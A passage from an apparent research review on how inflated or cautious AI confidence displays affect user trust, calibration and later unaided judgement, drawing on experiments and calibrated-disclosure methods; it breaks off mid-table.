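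The groups would have to be larger than in most existing studies. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, individual gains in accuracy had a standard deviation of about 8 points. With that much variation, an experiment needs about 112 people per group, or roughly 670 across all six groups, for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. With 42 people per group, the smallest difference it would have an 80% chance of detecting is about 5 points.

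Showing each person several hundred images would reduce some of this variation and show whether the effect of each display lasts. Giving feedback to half of each group would test whether people learn to discount an inflated number, as they did with immediate feedback in Li and Steyvers's study. Reliable comparisons within those halves would require twice as many participants.

If the AI's lead over users matters more, the inflated display should help with the stronger classifier and hurt with the weaker one. If fitting the curve to users matters more, a separate curve for each classifier should do at least as well as the calibrated display with both. The user-conditioned display has the best chance of helping with both classifiers, because it can show lower confidence to people with reliable judgement and higher confidence to everyone else. An initial block of images without advice would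 measure each person's own accuracy, so researchers could check whether a gain for weaker participants hides a loss for stronger ones.

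## What users do when the confidence proves wrong

Inflating an AI's displayed confidence puts higher numbers beside its mistakes without making them more frequent. Suppose an AI gives 100 pieces of advice, each with a 70% chance of being right, but displays 85% confidence. A user who takes that number at face value expects about 15 mistakes and gets about 30. Users who see the outcomes may trust the system less, or they may learn how accurate its advice is at a given displayed confidence. The 2022 tests of inflated confidence gave participants no feedback, so they could not detect either response. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they treated each participant as static, although people may adapt to an AI, and altering its confidence may affect how they adapt.

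### A betting game with confident mistakes

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game to study the loss of trust. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they had won. The questions had fictional premises, such as the discovery of a painting in a hidden vault, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

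On ordinary questions, the simulated AI was right 70% of the time. It showed 45% to 85% confidence when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. A control group saw only ordinary questions. Two other groups saw ten ordinary questions, then five altered ones, then another 45 ordinary ones. The altered questions had wrong answers shown with 70% to 100% confidence for one group, and right answers shown with 10% to 40% confidence for the other.

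The average bet was about 7 cents in the control group and 5 cents in the group that saw confident mistakes. Hesitant right answers also lowered bets, but much less. This difference matters to designers because an inflated display produces more confident mistakes, while an understated one produces more hesitant right answers. Bets fell in the hesitant group even though the AI had just been right five times in a row, so a mismatch between confidence and accuracy can damage trust even when the AI's answers are right.

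The two kinds of miscalibration reduced earnings by almost the same amount. After the interruption, participants earned 5.2 cents per question in the control group, 4.2 cents after hesitant right answers and 4.0 cents after confident mistakes. Lower bets cost money even when people judge well, because someone who is right 90% of the time gains 0.8 cents on average for every cent they bet.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident mistakes. The table shows how people bet and judged on the last 20 questions, long after the mistakes had stopped. The earnings cover question 19 onward, so they exclude the money people lost on the mistakes.

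| Confident mistakes | Average bet, last 20 questions | Right judgements, last 20 questions | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 5.0 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 4.0 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 3.7 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 2.9 cents |

People who had seen five confident mistakes ended up judging the AI's answers almost as well as the control group, but they still bet 1.5 cents less. The groups had only 27 to 39 people each, which may explain why the figures do not change smoothly from row to row.

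Distrust also spread to other kinds of questions. In a version of the experiment that mixed trivia with mathematics, the AI made confident mistakes in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other, more than half as much. A company that inflates the confidence of its assistant's medical answers could therefore also reduce trust in the assistant's travel advice.

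The game probably exaggerates the damage that a few confident mistakes would do elsewhere. In the ordinary questions, every answer above 55% confidence was right and every one below 45% was wrong, so the confident mistakes broke a pattern that had no earlier exceptions. Dhuliawala and colleagues call these questions calibrated because confidence was higher when the AI was right, but they don't meet the usual definition, under which 15% of the advice marked 85% is wrong. Users of a display calibrated in that sense would already have seen some confident mistakes. The session also took less than seven minutes on average, and the researchers suggest that longer gaps between uses might soften strong feelings of trust or mistrust.

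Past experience does help predict how people bet. A statistical model given only the current confidence mispredicted bets by 2.9 cents on average, while a similar model also given the person's earlier bets and results was off by 2.0 cents. The behaviour model behind the 2022 curve included no such history. A curve fitted to people's first reactions may therefore not suit the same people a month later.

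### Confident human advisers

Confidence makes human advisers persuasive before people see any mistakes, and sometimes even afterwards. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who estimated the chances that shares would rise. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

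In this design, which Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) describe in *Cheap talk and credibility*, both advisers always favoured the same direction. The overconfident adviser added 15 points, turning 65% into 80%, much as an inflated display would. Both were right on 18 of 24 shares, and the students received feedback on this. Sah and colleagues suggest that the feedback may have made the overconfident adviser look better. When both advisers were right, 80% was closer to the outcome than 65%, so the overconfident adviser came closer on 18 shares and was further off on six.

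A conspicuous mistake can reverse the preference for confidence. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues found that errors damage the credibility of confident witnesses more than that of hesitant ones. Jarrett (2007) describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students read a courtroom transcript in which a witness was either certain or unsure. They found the certain witness more credible, unless the transcript revealed that the witness had got the time of an event wrong by an hour and a half. When it did, they found the unsure witness more credible. In the other, 103 people first believed the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident, then switched to the less confident one after learning that both had made a mistake about something else that day.

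In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (2008), MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people assume a person's confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about that person's calibration.

Sah and colleagues tested how much people's judgment of a confident adviser depends on feedback. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs, received an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. The adviser's confidence averaged either 95% or 30%, and for the first five photographs the advice was either always right or always wrong. The 184 participants who learned the true weights gave the confident but inaccurate adviser the lowest credibility rating, 2.23 out of 5, compared with 2.84 for the hesitant and inaccurate one.

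Participants rated an inaccurate adviser more harshly if the adviser had been confident, but the adviser's confidence made no significant difference to how far they followed the advice. They moved 84% of the way toward an accurate adviser's estimates and 54% of the way toward an inaccurate one's.

Some of the 377 people in a second experiment received no feedback. They moved 93% of the way toward a confident adviser and 60% of the way toward a hesitant one, regardless of whether the advice was right. Others could give up one of their lottery tickets to get feedback. Of those with a hesitant adviser, 53% did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. If users treat an AI the same way, inflating its confidence makes them less likely to seek the feedback that would reveal the inflation.

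Results for human advisers may not apply exactly to AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that participants followed a language model's advice 83% of the time and another person's 65% of the time. A good track record also increased the language model's influence more than a person's.

### Learning what the numbers mean

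Users can also reinterpret a wrong number. Li and Steyvers tested this with the 200 people in their dot experiment, who had to judge from an AI's displayed confidence alone whether it was right. Each person made 50 judgements, learned the answer after each one and earned a cent for each they got right. The AI was right half the time. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four confidence scales.

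On the standard scale, the AI typically showed about 73% confidence when it was right and 27% when it was wrong. The overconfident scale added 1 to the log-odds of every number, which raised these to 88% and 50%. The underconfident scale subtracted 1. The reversed scale showed low numbers when the AI was right and high numbers when it was wrong.

| Scale | Accuracy, first 10 judgements | Accuracy, last 10 judgements | People who did not learn the scale |
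|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% | Under 15% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% | Under 15% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% | Under 15% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% | 44% |

People with the overconfident scale were initially about 7 percentage points less accurate than people with the standard scale, but by the end they did equally well. The reversed scale was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted people as not having learned a scale if they were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 judgements. Most of the people who didn't learn the reversed scale seem to have ended up ignoring the number, rather than continuing to believe that a higher number meant the AI was more likely to be right.

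### How the learning rule works

To explain the improvement, Li and Steyvers let the intercept b (baseline trust) and the slope w (sensitivity to the displayed confidence c) of their linear-in-log-odds model change after every answer. The model compares v, the user's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, with the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

error = outcome − v

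new b = b + (learning rate for b) × error

new w = w + (learning rate for w) × error × log(c/(1 − c))

The rule is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner model, a psychological model of how animals and people learn from surprises. The more an outcome differs from what the user expected, the more the user's beliefs change. The slope changes most when the displayed number is extreme, and not at all at 50%, where the log-odds are zero.

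For example, a user with the average starting values, an intercept of 0.60 and a slope of 0.69, reads a displayed 90% as 89%. If the AI is then wrong, the error is −0.89. For wrong answers on the overconfident scale, Li and Steyvers estimated average learning rates of 0.46 for the intercept and 0.05 for the slope. At those rates, the intercept falls to 0.19 and the slope to 0.59, so the user now reads 90% as 82%. The mistake at 90% also lowers their reading of 50% from 65% to 55%, because the intercept affects how they read every number. If the AI had been right, the reading of 90% would have risen only to 92%.

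The same rule therefore produces both a general loss of trust and a more accurate reading of the scale. Over the 50 judgements, the average intercept on the overconfident scale fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while the slope rose to between 2.7 and 2.9. A user with the average starting values believes the AI is more likely right than wrong whenever it shows more than about 30% confidence. With the final values, that cut-off is about 66%, close to the optimum of 73%.

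Learning was unusually easy in this experiment because anyone who knew the scale could nearly always work out the answer from the displayed number. When the AI displayed 60% confidence, it was right about 96% of the time on the standard scale and about 1% of the time on the overconfident one, so neither scale was calibrated.

More realistic distortions take longer to notice. If advice marked 85% confident is right 70% of the time, a user would have to keep count of about 50 outcomes at that level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference statistically. This may be another reason the students in the financial-adviser experiments still preferred the overconfident adviser after 24 outcomes.

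### Why learning removes the benefit

If a curve gives each honest estimate its own displayed number, the display carries the same information as the estimate. For example, if the screen always shows 85% when the honest estimate is 75%, advice marked 85% is right 75% of the time. A user who learns this from experience knows what an honest display would have shown.

The same result follows from the 2022 curve. The screen shows log-odds of αA + β, where A is the log-odds of the AI's recommended answer. A user can recover A by applying a slope of 1/α and an intercept of −β/α. For example, if the designer adds 1 to the log-odds, the user can subtract 1 and read a displayed 80% as the original 60%. Li and Steyvers found that people could make this kind of adjustment, though in their experiment it removed a harm of overconfidence rather than a benefit.

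Anna and Ben, the two judges of paintings from an earlier section, show how the benefit disappears. Inflating the AI's confidence from 75% to 85% led the overconfident Anna to copy it, which raised her score from 65 to 75. Once she learns that 85% means 75%, she goes back to her own answers, because she feels 80% sure of them, and her score falls back to 65. Ben, whose own answers are better than the AI's, regains the ten points he lost because of the inflated display.

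Feedback might also teach Anna how often she is wrong. She would then copy the AI when it displayed its unadjusted confidence of 75%, and inflation would be unnecessary. Someone whose only problem is misreading probabilities can learn to read unadjusted numbers correctly, as people with the standard scale did in the dot experiment. Inflation keeps its advantage only if users learn neither how accurate the AI is at each displayed level nor how accurate they are themselves.

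Users who discount the displayed confidence may end up worse off than if they had seen honest confidence from the start. Participants in the betting game regained most of their ability to judge the AI's answers but continued to bet less. The dot experiment could not have detected such reluctance, because participants had to judge every answer and could not choose how much to stake. The scales in the dot experiment also stayed the same throughout, whereas the betting game changed without warning. Inflating a new system's confidence from its first day is more like the dot experiment, while inflating the confidence of a system people already know is more like the betting game.

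Rounding can also leave even a perfect learner worse off. If the screen rounds to the nearest 10%, adding 1 to the log-odds makes honest estimates of 70% and 80% both appear as 90%, and no amount of experience lets the user tell them apart. An honest display with the same rounding would show 70% and 80%.

When users discount inflated confidence, a designer could inflate it further, for example by displaying an unadjusted 80% as 97% instead of 92%. But users could learn to discount that too, and each increase pushes more of the numbers toward 100%, where they become hard to tell apart. A display fitted to the user's own confidence avoids this cycle because its numbers match the outcomes for the people who see them, so experience gives those people no reason to discount it.

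### Where feedback is too rare to teach users

The benefit of inflating displayed confidence lasts longest where users seldom find out whether the advice was right. Jones and colleagues found that without feedback, people may not notice even extreme unreliability. In one of their experiments, students discussed science, logic and probability questions with a language model. On the first four questions, the model argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student had given with high confidence (95% on average).

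Among students who received the correct answer after each conversation, 67% gave in to the model that had been right before, compared with 21% for the model that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This shows that repeated use alone may not teach people how reliable an AI is. The students saw no calibrated or inflated percentage, so the experiment does not test inflation directly.

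Many users of real systems are in a similar position. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually ask AI about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting its mistakes. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A failed job application could have many causes besides the AI's advice, and some historical or political questions never get a definite answer. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* likewise describes most real-life feedback as spotty, delayed and biased.

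In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that a language model's false statements had not changed their trust, while 31% described a significant loss of trust. One participant trusted the information completely if a mistake would not matter, but only "70-80%" if it had to be correct.

In medicine, feedback is often both late and selective. Suppose an AI shows 95% confidence that a condition is absent on each of 100 X-rays, while its unadjusted estimate is 85%, and fifteen of the patients have the condition. The radiologist accepts the advice and sends everyone home. If only three of the fifteen return to the same hospital with symptoms, the radiologist learns of three mistakes in 100 cases and never hears about the other twelve. The inflated 95% then wrongly appears slightly too cautious.

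If doctors rarely learned how their cases turned out, inflating the AI's displayed confidence would keep any benefit it has, but the harm would stay hidden when the AI's advice is worse than the doctors' own judgement. The designer needs outcome data to tell whether inflation is helping or harming, and to calculate the honest estimate. A hospital that collects this data could also show it to its doctors, which would help them judge both the AI and themselves but would also teach them to discount an inflated display.

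### Telling users about the adjustment

Telling users about the adjustment could speed up the same learning. A user who knows the exact formula can reverse it immediately, although few people would do the log-odds arithmetic for every case. A table for converting displayed confidence to honest confidence would be more practical, but it would be simpler to display the honest confidence.

A vague warning is easier to give than an exact explanation but harder to use well, because users learn that they should trust the number less but not by how much. When Li and colleagues told participants that their AI was overconfident, the participants followed its wrong advice less often but also rejected more of its right advice. Some users might still respond to a higher number even after an exact explanation, much as people set a clock five minutes fast to avoid being late, but this would need testing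 with an AI's displayed confidence.

Showing the AI's past results is another way to make good advice more credible. In the second experiment by Sah and colleagues, people who saw free feedback rated a confident, accurate adviser's credibility at 4.41, while those who saw none rated it at 3.54. Without feedback, high confidence added only about 0.34 to an adviser's rating. But feedback on an accurate adviser did not make people follow the advice more closely, so greater credibility may not be enough to correct underuse.

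If a designer does not disclose the adjustment, users may discover it later, which also raises the moral question of whether the display deceived them. Explaining afterward can help in some cases. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), after a robot broke people's trust, that trust returned almost to its earlier level if the robot explained itself and only partly recovered if it did not. But explaining an inflated display truthfully would mean admitting that the designer chose the misleading number on purpose, which could give users a new reason to distrust the system.

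## Effects on the user's own confidence and unaided judgement

Displayed confidence can change users' confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the AI. After a morning with an assistant that shows 95% confidence on most cases, a user may be surer of their own answers without being any better at the task. If the change lasts, it also affects decisions the user later makes alone.

### Self-confidence drifts toward the AI's

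*As Confidence Aligns*, from the group that ran the city-photo experiments with overconfident and underconfident AI, tested for this effect. Its 270 American participants read short profiles and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone. In every stage they stated their confidence in their own answer, and in the middle stage they did so before seeing the AI's answer to that question. The AI was right on 80% of its questions with an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated. People on their own were right about 64% of the time.

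For each stage, the researchers measured the gap between a person's average confidence and the AI's 80.4%. The gap narrowed once the AI appeared and stayed narrower after it had gone. Half of the participants learned after each question whether they had been right, and their confidence drifted less:

| | Narrowing with the AI present | Narrowing after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.42 standard deviations | 0.30 |
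| No feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Feedback after each question | 0.32 | 0.18, not significant |

The AI's role made no detectable difference. Some participants used it as an adviser, some worked under a rule that adopted the more confident party's answer, and some only watched it decide.

In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so drifting toward 80% took their confidence further from their actual accuracy. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time but feels 74% sure is overconfident by 10 points. If their confidence rises to 77%, the gap grows to 13 points. The remaining participants could benefit because they were either underconfident or more confident than the AI.

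In the first stage, people who were surer of themselves were also slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17. In the later stages the correlations were 0.06 and 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. With 270 people, though, the drop could be due to chance. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which confidence tracked answer quality among people who declined an AI's advice but not among those who relied on it. Those participants chose whether to take the advice, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

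The income experiment cannot show that the AI's displayed confidence caused the drift in people's own confidence, because everyone saw the same AI and no group worked without one. Practice alone might have made people surer, and because most started below the AI's 80.4%, that would also have narrowed the gap. The researchers reply that some people who had been surer than the AI became less sure, but a few people's average confidence would fall by chance between any two sets of 40 questions.

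An experiment by Andreassen, Frith and Yon provides better evidence that another party's confidence can cause such a shift. Volunteers made difficult perceptual judgements alone or beside a partner they believed was another person. An algorithm controlled the partner and made it consistently confident or consistently unsure. According to Birkbeck's *Confidence is contagious, scientists find*, the university's account of the work, the volunteers' confidence moved in the partner's direction and stayed there when they went back to judging alone.

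People who match a partner's confidence may change only the confidence they express. *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* (Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, 2025) distinguishes matching for social reasons from a change in private confidence. A shift that persists after the partner is gone is easier to explain as a private change.

### Learning from an AI that understates its certainty

If people absorb an AI's level of confidence, a designer could use a cautious AI to make overconfident people more cautious. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports a preregistered test of this with 300 novices, who judged the probability that a pictured white blood cell was a "blast". Blasts are immature cells, and too many of them indicate cancer.

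After studying 40 examples, participants judged 100 cells and learned the true type of each. They then judged another 100, and after each judgement saw an AI's prediction instead of the true type. Finally, they judged 180 cells without feedback or AI predictions. Their chance of winning a $4 bonus was 1 minus their mean squared error in this last phase. This rule rewards people for stating their actual confidence, unlike the bonus in the 2022 painting study.

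All participants saw predictions from the same image classifier, which was right on about 94% of the cells, and they knew that figure. Only the display differed, with 100 people randomly assigned to each version:

- The original probabilities were too cautious for such an accurate model. The researchers had trained it to reproduce the averaged probability judgements of skilled human annotators, so it expressed roughly human levels of certainty.
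- The recalibrated probabilities matched the model's accuracy. More than 80% of them were at or beyond 10% or 90%.
- The third display gave only the answer, "blast" or "non-blast".

The table compares people's judgements in the first phase, before they saw the AI, with their judgements in the last phase. The squared calibration error is calculated like the expected calibration error (ECE), but averages squared gaps instead of absolute ones.

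| Display | Squared calibration error | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.206 → 0.159 | 70.3% → 73.9% |
| Recalibrated | 0.062 → 0.068 | 0.208 → 0.216 | 69.2% → 72.2% |
| Answer only | 0.067 → 0.067 | 0.214 → 0.215 | 67.3% → 69.9% |

Only the cautious display improved people's calibration. Squared error in that group fell by an estimated 0.020 (95% interval 0.011 to 0.030), while the other two groups showed no clear change. In the fitted model, when the average person in the cautious group gave a 90% chance that a cell was a blast, it was one about 68% of the time before they saw the AI and about 76% afterwards. Their overconfidence at that level therefore fell from about 22 percentage points to about 14.

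After a hundred rounds of feedback, all three groups were still badly overconfident, which fits earlier findings that learning the right answer after each judgement does little to improve calibration. But in the income experiment, feedback reduced the drift. The two results are compatible if feedback helps people resist someone else's level of confidence but does not help them work out how confident they should be.

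The recalibrated display did not measurably worsen the novices' calibration, although the income experiment might suggest that it would. The novices may have had little room to become more extreme, since almost half of their first-phase answers were already 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. This experiment therefore shows that a cautious display can help overconfident people, but it does not show that a confident display harms them.

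### A lower level of certainty, not a better eye

A novice's calibration can improve in two ways. Suppose a novice is 95% confident that each of ten cells is a blast, but only seven are. They could learn to say 70% for all ten, which would be calibrated but wouldn't help them tell which seven are blasts. Or they could learn which cells are hard, and say 100% for four of the blasts and 50% for the other six cells, three of which are blasts. They would know which cells to send to an expert only in the second case.

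The results suggest the first kind of learning. Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points in every group, with no clear difference between groups. The cautious group also did not clearly improve more than the others at separating blasts from the rest.

A further analysis tested the two explanations more directly by converting each person's stated probabilities into the observed frequencies they corresponded to. If someone had pulled every number toward 50% by the same formula, the conversion would undo the change, and the last phase would look like the first. If they had learned to tell easy cells from hard ones, their converted probabilities would spread further toward 0% and 100%.

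The spread increased very slightly in all three groups, including the one that had seen no probabilities. This analysis was exploratory and compared the curves by eye, but it agrees with the accuracy results. Both probability displays ranked the cells in the same order of certainty, so two of the groups had information about which cells were hard, but neither seems to have learned it.

The benefit therefore depends on the user. These novices benefited from the cautious numbers because they were right about 70% of the time but answered as if they were right far more often. The same display would presumably make underconfident users less calibrated. The conflict also grows as AI improves, because a more accurate model's calibrated estimates are closer to 0% and 100%, which makes them a worse example for beginners to imitate.

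The experiment's participants were novices recruited online who worked on one perceptual task with one model, and most finished within an hour. The experiment did not test whether the improvement lasts until the next day, carries over to another task or occurs in trained pathologists. A similar earlier experiment by the same group, which showed feedback and AI predictions together, also found that the displays had different effects.

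### Better answers today or better judgement later

A bolder display may raise accuracy while the AI is present, as in the 2022 painting study, whereas a more cautious one may teach people better. Anna and Ben, the two judges of paintings, show how these aims can conflict even for one person. Both feel 80% sure of every answer, but Anna is right on 65% of them and Ben on 85%. Suppose that their self-confidence moves a fifth of the way toward whatever the AI displays:

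| Display | Self-confidence afterwards | Anna's calibration gap | Ben's calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI | 80% | 15 points | 5 points |
| 85% | 81% | 16 points | 4 points |
| 65% | 77% | 12 points | 8 points |

With the 85% display, Anna gets ten more answers right while she has the AI, but she is slightly more overconfident when she next works alone. With the 65% display, she judges her own ability more accurately, but she keeps her own, worse answers while she has the AI. Both effects are reversed for Ben.

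NUS Computing's *When AI Confidence Rubs Off on Us* (2025), an account of the income experiment by the researchers' university, suggests that an AI could raise its confidence for people who doubt themselves too much and lower it for people who doubt themselves too little. This would show Anna a lower number, whereas an adjustment chosen for immediate accuracy would show her a higher one.

A bold display might also weaken its own effect over time, because people who become surer of themselves are harder to persuade. Among participants who used the AI as an adviser in the income experiment, those with worse-calibrated self-confidence more often kept a wrong answer when the AI was right. They also followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but their final accuracy was slightly lower. These are correlations between people, so they do not show that the drift in self-confidence caused the errors.

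No experiment has yet shown both sides of the conflict with a single display. The painting study inflated the AI's confidence but did not test people after the AI was gone, so the inflated display's effect on later judgement is unmeasured. The blood-cell study used a cautious display but did not let people revise their answers after seeing the AI's output, so that display's effect on accuracy with the AI present is also unmeasured.

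### When teaching is worth the cost

Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) analyse a similar choice mathematically in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*. Their algorithm chooses which pieces of information a person should look at, and the person learns how much weight each piece deserves by using it. The algorithm does not display confidence.

In their example, a doctor can order three tests whose true weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The doctor believes the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15, and so badly overreacts to the first test, which is also the most informative. Each test used adds the squared difference between the doctor's weight and the true one to the expected error, and each test left out adds its squared true weight. For a single patient, the algorithm should therefore recommend only the second and third tests. But a doctor who never uses the first test never learns what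 it means. If one use is enough to learn a test's true weight, the errors add up as follows:

| Patient | All three tests, error | Running total | Second and third tests only, error | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2525 | 0.2525 | 0.0925 | 0.0925 |
| Second | 0 | 0.2525 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |
| Third | 0 | 0.2525 | 0.09 | 0.2725 |

Teaching does worse at first but is ahead from the third patient on. Over an unlimited series of patients, teaching is still better if the designer gives each patient less weight than the one before, as long as each counts for more than 64% of the previous one. Noti and colleagues call this relative weight the algorithm's patience. They prove that algorithms with more patience choose more informative tests, as do algorithms that advise faster learners. In an emergency, where only the present patient matters, the familiar tests may be the right choice.

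The same reasoning suggests how to choose between a bold display and a cautious one, although in their model the doctor keeps the algorithm's help indefinitely. Suppose that a bold display prevents two more errors per 100 cases than a cautious one, but a trainee who has learned from the cautious display makes one fewer error per 100 cases when later working alone. Over 500 training cases, the cautious display leads to ten more errors, and the trainee must then handle 1,000 cases alone to make up for them. A hospital could avoid most of these extra errors by showing the cautious numbers, openly labelled as adjusted, only on old cases whose outcomes the trainee can no longer affect.

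The assumed gain of one error in 100 is optimistic, because the blood-cell study found that calibration improved but accuracy did not. Better calibration helps mainly with decisions that depend on how sure a person is, such as whether to ask for a second opinion. A novice who refers every cell they are less than 80% sure about would refer more cells after seeing the cautious display, but would be no better at identifying which cells need referral.

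### Practice with and without the AI

People's later skill may depend more on how they use an AI than on the confidence it displays. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. AI help improved results on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension while it was available, but people did worse and gave up more often once it was removed. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people asked for more help with logic puzzles when help was easier to get, and that those who asked did worse after the help ended. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), participants increasingly agreed with the AI over several weeks instead of learning to detect false claims themselves.

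*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models how skill losses could build up. In the model, beyond a certain point, a learner who delegates to an AI performs worse than one who never had it. Learners who start above a skill threshold eventually catch up, while those who start below it settle into low skill and permanent reliance.

None of this research varied displayed confidence, but it suggests that showing higher confidence may also make people put less effort into their own answers, if it works by getting more of them to copy the AI. The blood-cell experiment avoided this problem by having participants commit to a judgement before seeing each AI prediction, so every group got the same practice.

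## Improving decisions while keeping the confidence calibrated

Inflating the displayed confidence helps mainly when it gets people to follow an AI that is more accurate than they are. A designer can try to get the same gain without showing a false number, either by displaying the AI's estimate more or less precisely or by letting the AI decide some cases alone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a way to choose between these options in their study of fact-checking. They updated the study in August 2026 to cover a newer AI model.

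### One curve for predicting decisions

The method depends on a curve, V(x), the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing a calibrated estimate of x. In fact-checking, x is the AI's probability that a statement is true. If people who see 70% classify 74 of every 100 such statements correctly, V(0.7) is 0.74. The curve already reflects any overconfidence, neglect of the AI or loss of effort, so the designer doesn't need to model each separately. The designer needs only data on past decisions by people who saw calibrated estimates.

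The curve shows whether merging estimates would help. Suppose the AI's estimate is 50% for half of the statements and 70% for the other half, with V(0.5) = 0.70 and V(0.7) = 0.74. If people see the two numbers separately, they are right 72% of the time on average. The designer could instead show 60% for every statement. This is still calibrated, because 60% of the statements are true. Whether it helps depends on how well people do when they see 60%:

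| V(0.6) | Accuracy with separate numbers | Accuracy with 60% for all | Effect of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 72% | 75% | +3 points |
| 0.68 | 72% | 68% | −4 points |

On a graph, showing separate numbers gives the midpoint of a straight line between the two known points, while merging them gives the height of the curve between those points. Merging therefore helps where the curve is above the line and hurts where it is below. If the curve never rises above a straight line between any two of its points, it is convex, and showing every estimate in full works best.

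V is always convex for a rational person whose evidence is independent of the AI's, because they can ignore any detail they don't need. It can be non-convex if people stop checking when the AI seems sure. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which a more precise AI signal reduced people's effort so much that they were less accurate than with a vaguer one.

### What an honest display can show

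The idea of choosing what to reveal comes from Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics that studies how to influence people's decisions by choosing what information they receive. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) traces it to a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, and to earlier work by Luis Rayo and Ilya Segal, who found that the best disclosure policy typically merges cases into coarse groups.

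The main constraint is that the displayed probabilities must average to the true overall rate. If 60% of statements are true, a display whose numbers average 75% can't be calibrated. The designer is also limited by the AI's information, and can merge the AI's estimates but can't spread them further apart while keeping the display calibrated. For example, if the AI gives only estimates of 50% and 70%, the designer can't show 40% and 80% instead, even though those would also average 60%, because the designer can't tell which statements belong in which group.

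Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, examine how to stay within the constraint when people react too weakly. In one example, an online marketplace warns merchants about possible fraud. Suppose 75 of 300 orders are fraudulent, and the marketplace's operator knows which and wants merchants to check as many orders as possible. A merchant checks an order only if the chance of fraud seems to be at least 60%. If the merchant is rational, the operator can put a warning on all 75 fraudulent orders and 50 genuine ones, because 75 of 125 is 60%.

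Suppose the merchant moves only 70% of the way from the overall rate of 25% toward the probability that the warning implies. For the merchant to reach 60%, the warning has to imply 75%, since 25 + 0.7 × 50 = 60. An inflated display would change the label from 60% to 75%, but an honest operator must remove the warning from 25 genuine orders, so that 75 of the 100 orders still flagged are fraudulent.

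The operator may not know how strongly the merchant reacts to warnings. Pan and colleagues propose starting with strong warnings and weakening them in small steps until the merchant stops acting. They start strong because a warning that is too weak has no effect, while one that is slightly too strong does the operator little harm. They prove that merchants who under-react in this way end up no worse off than with no warnings. But a merchant who wanted to avoid needless checks would do better still if the operator marked only the 75 fraudulent orders. Keeping the confidence calibrated therefore does not ensure that a display serves its user, because the designer may have other goals.

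### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues had no such conflict, since they wanted participants to be right and paid them for accuracy. In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, of which about 65% were true. For each statement, participants saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access. They could search the web before giving their own probability, and then learned the right answer.

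Participants were right on 73.5% of statements, and the AI alone would have been right on 73.3%. But when the AI's estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so they knew or found things that the AI did not. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI.

They failed to do so mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, as described earlier. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the small remaining neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1 points.

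Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI's estimate was 50%. This made their own judgement only slightly less reliable, so V remained approximately convex. Merging estimates therefore offered no gain, and the best honest display was the full probability. The best policy was to let the AI decide the statements on which it did better than people, and to show people the full probability for the rest.

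In September 2024, 2,000 new participants tested five policies, judging eight statements under each. The first column shows what the researchers expected from the July data:

| Policy | Expected accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without AI estimates | 67.3% | 68.9% |
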